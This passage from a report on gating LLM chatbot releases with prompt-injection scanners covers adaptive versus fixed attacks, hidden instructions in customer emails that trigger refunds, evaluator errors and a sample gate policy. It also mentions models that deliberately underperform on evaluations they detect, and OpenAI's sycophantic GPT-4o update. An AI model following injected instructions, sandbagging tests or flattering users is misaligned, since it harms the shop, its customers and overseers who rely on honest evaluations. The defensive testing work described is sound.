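| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
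| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attack success rates depends on which cases are attacked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. But to save money, the study ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, and reported the best attack against each defence. The rate over all cases could be much lower.

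A team could respond by choosing a scanner that adapts its attacks. This helps, but a pass then depends on how good the scanner's attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, concludes that fixed attacks stopped being a useful test of prompt injection in mid-2025 and that human attackers may be approaching the same point, especially with Gemini models. A more capable automated attacker still reliably got models to follow injected instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The instructions asked for random harmless actions, so the models had less reason to refuse than they would with a theft. Even so, improving the attacker, like any other scanner upgrade, can cause an unchanged product to fail.

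A failed adaptive attack can also mean that the attack didn't work properly. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing a defence against prompt injection with a published adaptive attack. In most set-ups the attacker had no successes to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The paper doesn't count this failure as a sign of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Kaur's solution is to run the same attack on a system with a known weakness. Suppose an attack program beats 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is strong rise by a factor of nine, because the attack fails against 90% of strong systems and 10% of weak ones. If it instead beat 85% of strong systems, the factor would be only 1.5 (15% divided by 10%). These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and few teams know the real ones for their scanner. The shop from the earlier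 examples could get a rough idea by removing the refund limit from a copy of its chatbot and checking whether the scanner can steal any money.

An attacker who sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply has made one attempt in Kaur's sense, which counts as one trial. A team that enters 100 into the formula for a clean scan will get a bound that is far too low.

### Weaknesses the scan never reaches

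Hassler and colleagues found that the fuzzers missed bugs in two ways. In some programs, such as OpenSSL, many of the missed bugs were in code that the fuzzer never ran. In others, the fuzzer ran the faulty code but never created the conditions that trigger the bug. More attempts may trigger bugs in code the fuzzer already runs, but they can find the other bugs only if they eventually reach the code containing them.

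A scan that tests a shop's chatbot only through the chat window doesn't test how it handles email. The chatbot can get a perfect score across thousands of messages and still issue a refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's email. The same applies to web pages, product reviews and documents that the chatbot retrieves while it works. Scanners can test these routes, but somebody has to connect the scanner to them, which is much harder than pointing it at the model.

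The wording of a user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues compared tasks in which the user spells out the action, tasks in which the user names the action but leaves the details to a document, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. The shop built its chatbot for that kind of task, such as "Deal with this customer's email," so a scan that asks for a summary of the email would probably make the chatbot look safer than it is.

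Sometimes the weakness exists only in the real environment. One bug in the fuzzer study appears only on 32-bit systems, and no fuzzer triggered it because the researchers had compiled everything for 64-bit systems. Similarly, a team might scan a test copy of its chatbot that can't issue refunds, to avoid paying out real money during the scan. That scan can show that the chatbot agreed to a refund, but not whether the payment system would have stopped it.

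A scan that stops after ten messages also can't show what the chatbot does after fifty, or when a customer returns a week later and the chatbot still has notes from the first conversation.

A model may also behave differently in a scan than in normal use. Some models write that they are being tested, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model that mentions a test hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour because of it. But many of a scanner's prompts are famous jailbreaks that no customer would send, so a model can easily recognise them. If it responds more carefully as a result, the scan will understate the risk.

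### Does a pass change what people do?

Overrating a passed scan is harmful only when people act on it. False assurance here means that a team changes its behaviour because the scan passed. It does less human testing, gives the product wider permissions or makes a stronger public claim than it would have without the pass. Overconfidence in the scanner makes these changes more likely but doesn't prove that they happen.

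There is fairly good evidence about what people believe these tools can find. For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 software practitioners about static analysis tools for security. The participants didn't expect any tool to find everything, but they generally expected it to find every vulnerability of the kinds it claims to cover. One admitted having no evidence for this belief and cited the tool's user ratings. Only one of the 20 had chosen a tool by comparing candidates on a set of tests.

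Nearly all of them said they would accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed vulnerabilities. One, who works on car sensors, said of a missed vulnerability, "that one is going to kill you". Yet most weren't worried about flaws in their own tools, because they expected manual review to catch whatever a tool missed. They also valued the tools because manual review misses things, but hardly anyone had measured how well either worked.

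Teams that use scanners as release gates will probably read too much into a pass. A category called "prompt injection" may cover only 40 known wordings sent through the chat window, but the developer sees just the category's name and a green mark, and has to look up what was tested.

The interviews don't show that anyone tested less because a tool had found nothing. Several participants said that tools complemented manual review by removing simple mistakes so that people could concentrate on harder ones, which would make human testing better. In the clearest case of harm, the car-sensor company lost a couple of million after managers decided not to run its two static analysis tools on a minor fix. The interviewee believed that static analysis could have found the vulnerability. No one in the study is known to have lost as much by trusting a scan.

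OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a launch in which good metrics outweighed human doubts. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late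 on Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

OpenAI based this launch decision on a trial with ordinary users, not on a scanner gate. Its safety evaluations could also block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company kept its human testing but gave it less weight than the numbers. The case shows that favourable measurements can outweigh a correct human warning, even at a company with plenty of expertise. It does not show how often a passed scan outweighs such a warning at an ordinary software company.

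A company could run a small experiment to test whether a passed scan causes false assurance. It would scan every release, showing the result to a random half of its manual testers before they start and to the rest only after they finish. If testers who see a pass spend fewer hours or report fewer problems than the others, the pass causes false assurance. If both groups work equally hard, the worry is exaggerated, at least for testing. Permissions and public claims are harder to randomise, but the company could record whether anyone cited a passed scan when they asked for either.

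### Scan results as compliance evidence

A company can also show a passed scan to outsiders, such as a large customer, an auditor or a regulator. Companies sometimes adopt static analysis tools for this reason. Ami and colleagues interviewed someone in financial technology who thought their company had chosen its tool because of PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, or some other regulation, but couldn't remember which. A tool bought for this purpose is of some use as soon as it has run, even if it finds very little.

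Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main evidence for their decisions about AI models. The statement is general and doesn't refer to a particular law, and the value of a scan depends on what a rule requires. A dated scan report is direct evidence that a company met a requirement to test for attacks. It is only limited evidence that the product meets a requirement to withstand them, because the scan's sample size and choice of attacks restrict what it can show.

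Even for the limited claim, an auditor needs numbers that companies often leave out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which gives a plausible range of 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts. Anthropic collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per reply, which a customer would want to know because users receive individual replies.

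A scanner gate report that gives only "pass" is weak evidence. To judge what the pass shows, an auditor needs the number of attempts and successes in each category, the evaluator's error rates, the excluded probes and the routes the scan tested. Most of this is already in the scanner's logs and settings, so a company that can't provide it probably hasn't looked at it.

### Known failures that come back

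After the April release, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Those tests may not find the next unexpected problem, but they should make it much harder for the same one to return unnoticed. Programmers call this regression testing, and a scanner gate is well suited to it.

Most of the objections to a pass don't apply when a team retests an attack it has already fixed, because the team wants to know only whether that attack works again, and the attack doesn't need to represent anything else. Suppose the shop fixes the refund attack that worked in 12 of 100 attempts, and a later change to the system prompt undoes the fix. If the attack works 12% of the time again, a scan that tries it five times has only a 47% chance of detecting the problem. With 20 attempts the chance is 92%, and with 100 detection is almost certain. A team can run 100 attempts at each of a few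 attacks that have already caused trouble, even if it can't do that for every probe.

Static analysis can serve the same purpose. *QLCoder* (2025) presents a system that turns known vulnerabilities into search rules for CodeQL. It proposes checking every pull request against the project's own past vulnerabilities, but does not measure how many bugs this would stop. A rule written for one vulnerability can also find similar ones, and one of the system's rules led to two previously unknown bugs in other projects. Replaying a known jailbreak covers less, because an attacker who changes a few words may get a different result.

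Old attacks are also worth blocking for their own sake. Nasr and colleagues, who beat every filter they tested, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. A shop with a public chatbot will probably meet many more people who copy jailbreaks from forums than skilled attackers who run adaptive searches. A fixed scan is worth running before each release because it shows whether those copied jailbreaks currently work.

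## Gate designs that keep findings acted on

Google and Facebook (now Meta) each built static analysis that thousands of developers act on, after earlier attempts that developers ignored. The failed attempts are also useful for designing a scanner gate, because Facebook's developers responded very differently to the same analysis when the company later changed how it delivered the findings.

### Google's limit on useless warnings

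*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to use FindBugs. In 2006, Google ran it every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011. Useless warnings had made developers distrust the tool, and developers who had each chosen their own filters no longer saw the same results.

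Google's later system, Tricorder, limits "effective false positives", which Google defines as warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. These include correct warnings that the developer misunderstands, but not wrong warnings that lead to a useful tidy-up.

The limit on effective false positives depends on how much a warning interrupts people. A check that stops code from compiling must produce none, and its findings must be easy to fix. A check that only comments in code review may produce up to 10%. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment, and if the "Not useful" clicks pass 10%, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its author improves it.

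In a later account, Google puts the overall rate just below 5%. The daily clicks that Sadowski and colleagues report, more than 5,000 for "Please fix" and 250 for "Not useful", give about the same figure. If Google calculates the rate from clicks, it misses the warnings that people ignore without clicking either button, so the true rate could be higher. The paper's first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily".

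### Facebook's two deliveries of the same analysis

Facebook first ran its analysis tool Infer every night on its entire Android codebase. The team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false positives. When Infer commented on new changes during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

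Developers explained that the nightly issues had pulled them away from other work and often concerned code they didn't know. A comment in code review reached the person who had just written the code.

This wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly list was short and covered old code that had already survived testing, while the review comments covered new mistakes, so timing, ownership and the age of the bugs all changed together. But the false-positive rate stayed the same, so better accuracy can't explain the jump.

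Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, is a closer model for a scanner. In its most reliable categories, it comments directly on a code change. In less reliable ones, an on-call security engineer checks the alarm first and can block the change. Everything else goes on a list for security engineers. Only about a third of the categories had reached code review, but in six months they accounted for 211 severe issues, compared with 122 from the list. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports. The list worked better than Google's dashboard, probably because security engineers read it as part of their job.

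Most companies can't copy all of this. Nearly all of Google's developers share one code store, one build system and one review tool, so a central team can fix a problem everywhere before it turns on a strict check. Facebook had enough important code to justify embedded teams of analysis experts. A small company uses someone else's scanner, and if an evaluator is bad, the company may have to replace that evaluator or wait for a new version. The people who built these systems also wrote both accounts.

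Two lessons should still carry over to scanners: a check should block only if its findings are nearly always useful, and a finding should reach someone who can act on it while they are still working on the change.

### What a second evaluator adds

A scanner's findings can be more useful if a second evaluator judges every reply the first one flags and the scanner reports only the replies that both flag. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a single evaluator with the illustrative error rates from earlier (a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3) flags 330 replies, and 14% of those findings are real.

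If a second evaluator has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real successes and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of failed attacks. That leaves about 126 findings, of which 32% are real. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading time falls from 55 hours to 21, but the pair misses about 10 of the 50 real successes, twice as many as the first evaluator alone.

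Two evaluators often make the same mistakes, though. If each flags a kind of reply with probability $q$ and their verdicts on that kind have correlation $\rho$, both flag it with probability

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

| Second evaluator | Findings | Real successes among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 45 | 14% |
| Same error rates, independent | 126 | 41 | 32% |
| Same error rates, correlation 0.2 | 167 | 41 | 25% |
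| Same error rates, correlation 0.39 | 206 | 42 | 21% |
| Same error rates, correlation 1 | 330 | 45 | 14% |
| Sensitivity 0.85, false-positive rate 0.1, independent | 67 | 38 | 57% |

The correlations of 0.2 and 0.39 are realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Neither study had judges score a scanner's attacks, so the correlation could differ for that task.

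Noumi and colleagues recommend adding a second judge from another provider, or a rule that checks something that isn't available to the first judge. The rule is probably the better choice, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. For a refund attack, the rule can check whether the payment system recorded a refund.

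They calculated the 57% rather than measuring it, because they hadn't yet built the second judge for their own platform. They also advise recording a reply as unscorable if rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdict.

A majority vote among several judges may be no more accurate than the best single judge. When Erez and colleagues combined three models this way, accuracy was 88.1%, slightly below the 89.3% of the best model alone.

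### Which categories may block

A category should be able to block a release only after someone has compared its evaluator with human labels. If a team required a 90% match, garak's own evaluators would qualify in four of the 22 categories where Erez and colleagues checked accuracy. If the team could use either garak's evaluator or Grok-4.1 in each category, 15 would qualify. The best few replacements added only 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

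The study, though, averages only eight human labels per category, which is too few to approve any category. At ten minutes per reply, labeling 100 replies in one category takes about 17 hours. A team can do that for a few categories but not for all 25. It also has to label a new sample when it changes the model.

The scanner can still run the other categories and report the results, but people may not read them, as happened with Google's dashboard. Assigning the results to a specific person who can hold a release, like Facebook's engineer on call, should help.

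Findings that stay under a limit can also become permanent. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed a gate for a marketing assistant over 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases. The gate rejected two builds, both because too few answers cited sources. The required 95% pass rate on safety tests never changed a decision. The safety score was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs with 106. Possibly the same few tests failed every time and nobody fixed the failures because the gate tolerated them.

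### Comparing releases and limiting reruns

The scanner should run the same attacks on the new and previous releases at the same time. If only the new release gets worse, the change under test is the likely cause. If both get worse, the provider has probably changed the model. Customers are then already using a release with the same weakness, so blocking the new one doesn't protect them, and the team should treat the result as an incident.

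*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an example of what such a comparison can catch. A new version of a ticket-sorting prompt added policy reminders, but the share of replies that complied with policy fell from about 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from about 96% to 88% on IT tickets. Someone who read only the new prompt would probably have expected an improvement.

Running both releases doubles the number of calls, and the comparison can miss a slow decline. A product that gets one point worse with every release may pass each comparison and be 12 points worse after 12 releases, so the gate needs a fixed limit as well.

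The team should also decide before the first failure how many reruns it will allow and how it will combine the results. For the 100-attempt gate that fails at six successes, the team could run another 100 attempts after a failure and block the build if the two batches together have 12 or more successes.

| Rule | A build at 4% passes | A build at 8% passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 79% | 18% |
| Up to two runs, keeping any pass | 96% | 33% |
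| Up to two runs, with the second decision based on all 200 attempts | 92% | 22% |

Pooling removes most false failures and lets through only a few more bad builds, but it works only if the pipeline links scans of identical code.

### Exclusions with an owner and an expiry date

Every exclusion should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. An expiry date would have forced the shop in the earlier malware example to review the category before or soon after it switched to a weaker model. The scanner should still run excluded probes occasionally, without blocking releases, so that the owner has results to review.

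Microsoft has used something similar for old static-analysis warnings, as Ayewah, Yang and Sielaff describe in *Instrumenting Static Analysis Tools on the Desktop*. Code couldn't move to a higher branch until developers had fixed every warning from a critical set of checks. When the company added a check to that set, it hid the warnings about existing code, and teams usually fixed those in a planned clean-up early in the next product cycle. Some of the developers they interviewed said that teams fix only the most serious issues close to a milestone, so an expiry date should fall soon after a big release rather than shortly before one.

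People may renew exclusions without looking at them, so the team should count renewals. It should also ask why someone wanted the exclusion. When Google removed its developers' personal filters, developers complained immediately, and the people who could fix the checkers learned of two problems the filters had hidden from them. A C++ checker had been running on files in another language, and another checker was so rarely useful that Google turned it off.

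### Hidden probes and planted weaknesses

Hiding some attacks from developers shows whether a guardrail works only on the attacks they can read. If 2% of 200 visible attacks succeed and 8% of 200 hidden ones do, the difference is almost three standard errors, and the guardrail probably overfits the visible attacks. The comparison is fair only if the split between visible and hidden attacks is random.

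A hidden attack doesn't stay hidden for long, because developers have to see it to fix the problem, and somebody then has to write a replacement. A team that gets many pass-or-fail results can also gradually tune its product to the hidden attacks without seeing them, so the owner should rotate some of them even if none has leaked.

The closest published example is Maiorano's marketing assistant, whose test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, drawn from real use, earlier failures and newly written attacks. Scores fell somewhat as the tests got harder, which Maiorano takes as evidence against overfitting. This is weak evidence, because harder tests would also lower an overfitted product's score. Adding scenarios also doesn't keep the test set hidden from developers.

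Teams can test the scanner by planting a weakness in a copy of the product, like the removed refund limit in the last section, and checking that the gate blocks that copy. In Maiorano's ticket-sorting experiment, removing the safety rules from the prompt cut policy compliance to zero on two sets of tickets, from 97% on one and 93% on the other, and the gate blocked both versions.

The gate also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by only 2 points on one set. That is about one ticket out of 60, so the failure could easily be due to chance. A gate that sensitive might also block unchanged builds, so the team should include some unchanged copies and count how often the gate blocks them.

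Planting weaknesses takes little effort but produces small samples. If the scan finds 8 of 10 planted weaknesses, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The weaknesses also shouldn't be too obvious. Deleting one sentence from the system prompt is a harder test than deleting all the safety rules.

### What to measure beside and outside the gate

The scan should include ordinary requests as well as attacks, so that the team notices any extra refusals. Wynter's check for deleted files worked on the same principle. The team needs a set of requests with known correct outcomes and has to update it when the shop's rules change.

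Human testing and adaptive attacks should stay outside the gate because they take too long for a pipeline and their results depend on the attacker's skill. The team should set the amount of this testing in advance so that it isn't cut after a series of passes.

These tests also show what the scanner misses. Facebook used outside bug reports and manual security reviews to count the bugs that Zoncolan should have found but missed, and knew of about 11. A team can likewise record every successful attack that a tester or customer finds in a category the scan had passed. After solving the problem, the team can add that attack to the fixed list.

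### A complete policy for a customer-service assistant

The shop from the earlier examples might release a new version of its support chatbot every week. Before each release, it would connect the chatbot to working copies of its email, payment and voucher systems and run the following tests.

| Test | Attempts | What counts as a success | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a stranger's card | 300, by chat and email | A refund in the test payment system | Any success blocks |
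| Another customer's data | 300, by chat and email | Details of an invented customer in a reply or tool call | Any success blocks |
| Vouchers the customer hasn't earned | 200 | A voucher in the test system | 12 or more successes trigger a second 200; 24 or more in the 400 block |
| Malware; abusive language | 100 each | Both evaluators flag the reply | Report only; a named reader can hold the release |
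| Ordinary requests, many of them for refunds | 300 | The correct action in the test systems | A result more than 5 points below the previous release blocks |

The attacks that can block a release don't need a language model as a judge. This avoids most evaluator errors, although a search for an invented customer's details will miss a reworded leak. The shop can tolerate a few wrong vouchers but not a stolen refund, so only vouchers have a limit above zero. The voucher rule blocks a product about 2% of the time if its true attack success rate is 4%, and about 86% of the time if the rate is 8%.

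If the refund and customer-data attacks never work on an acceptable product, the whole gate is expected to wrongly block about 3% of releases, or one or two a year. If more than 2% of the attempts in any test get no verdict, the scan is incomplete and the release waits while the scanner repeats those attempts.

One scan makes about 1,300 attempts, or 2,600 with the previous release alongside. At the speed assumed earlier, this takes a little over 20 minutes. The rest of the policy has uneven support:

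| Part | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early check | Run a known refund attack 100 times on every pull request that changes the prompt, tools, guardrails or model | Static analysis only (Facebook's fix rates) |
| Right to block | A judge-based category needs at least 100 human labels first, and new ones when the model changes | Scanners for evaluator errors; static analysis for the effect on developers |
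| Second evaluator | Use it in report-only categories | Scanners for the problem; the gain is a calculation |
| Previous release | Run the same attacks on both versions at the same time | One test of prompts for a language model; static analysis |
| Reruns | Allow one second batch, for vouchers only, and pool the results | Ordinary software builds for people's behaviour; the pass rates are calculations |
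| Exclusions | Name an owner and a reason, set a limit of 90 days, and run excluded probes monthly | Static analysis only, and it shows the problem, not that expiry dates solve it |
| Hidden probes | Hide half of the attacks in each blocking category and replace 20 a month | Guardrail tests for overfitting; none for rotation |
| Usefulness | Run the ordinary requests in the first table | Guardrail tests and coding agents |
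| Planted weaknesses | Test ten weakened and ten unchanged copies each quarter | One small test of a gate for a language model |
| Human and adaptive testing | Spend two days a quarter, whatever the scans show | Attacks on defences for language models |

A scan of the shop's product can pass while people gradually stop using the gate properly, so somebody should also check a few figures every month. Ayewah and colleagues designed Microsoft's system to count how often developers opened each type of warning and how many warnings of that type they fixed, suppressed or ignored. A type that developers often open but rarely fix is worth investigating. The paper had no usage data yet, so it shows what to count but gives no normal values for comparison.

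| Monthly figure | Sign that the gate is decaying |
|---|---|
| Findings that led to a change, by category | Fewer than 90% in a blocking category |
| Report-only findings that nobody opened | The share rises |
| Scans repeated outside the rerun rule | Any |
| Changes to limits | Most of them loosen a limit soon after a failure |
| Exclusions | The total grows, or owners renew them without reading new results |
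| Success rates of hidden and visible attacks | The gap widens |
| Ordinary requests completed | A slow fall across several releases that all passed |
| Planted weaknesses found, updated each quarter | Fewer than in the previous quarter |
| Attacks that people found in categories the scan had passed | The number rises |

The 90% figure is the complement of Google's 10% limit. If a blocking category falls below 90%, the shop should move it to report-only until someone repairs the check. For the refund attack, the shop should repair the check immediately and have a person test each release in the meantime.

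The policy needs an owner who isn't waiting for the release. Writing 20 attacks at 15 minutes each and reading 60 transcripts would take that person about two days a month. A team that can't spare the time should keep only the tests for refunds, customer data and ordinary requests, because three maintained tests are likely to last longer than 25 neglected categories.
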